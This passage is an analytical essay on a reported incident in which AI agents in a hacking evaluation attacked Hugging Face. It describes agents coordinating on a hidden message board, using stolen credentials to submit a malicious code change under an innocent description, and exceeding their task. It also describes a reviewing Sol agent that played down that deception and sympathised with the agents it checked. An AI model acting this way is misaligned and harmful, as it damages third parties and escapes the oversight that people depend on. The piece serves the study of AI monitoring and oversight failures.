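The Hugging Face attack shows that an agent can do serious harm without a goal that outlasts its task. As far as METR could tell, the agents attacked to learn how to pass their test, and they lost interest partly because they found little that helped. The attack does not show that they had acquired open-ended goals. One of METR's investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it "a major warning shot".

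### When people ignore the monitors

An open agency also needs separate monitors that report to people, and in this case that arrangement partly worked. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the attack began, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software system as a message board, but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

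On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the system. The staff who investigated found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and they took it offline and fixed several weaknesses. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

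OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. More varied AI systems would not have fixed this, because the warning came from a conventional monitoring tool and people judged it unimportant. Drexler expects people to update plans based on what monitors report, but those people need to know which reports should make them stop.

### Investigating agents with a copy of one of them

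The investigation itself relied on AI agents to check other AI agents. METR had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, so its researchers had to delegate most of the reading to other agents. The agents that did this reading ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had a second Sol agent review the case, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

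METR did not notice Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. It warned that reading so much about agents colluding might have made Sol more likely to collude. The arrangement was still useful, since three people could not have read the records in six days, and Sol found much of the evidence against the agents, some of which were other copies of Sol. But the second reviewer had the same sympathies as the first, which a model from another developer might not have had.
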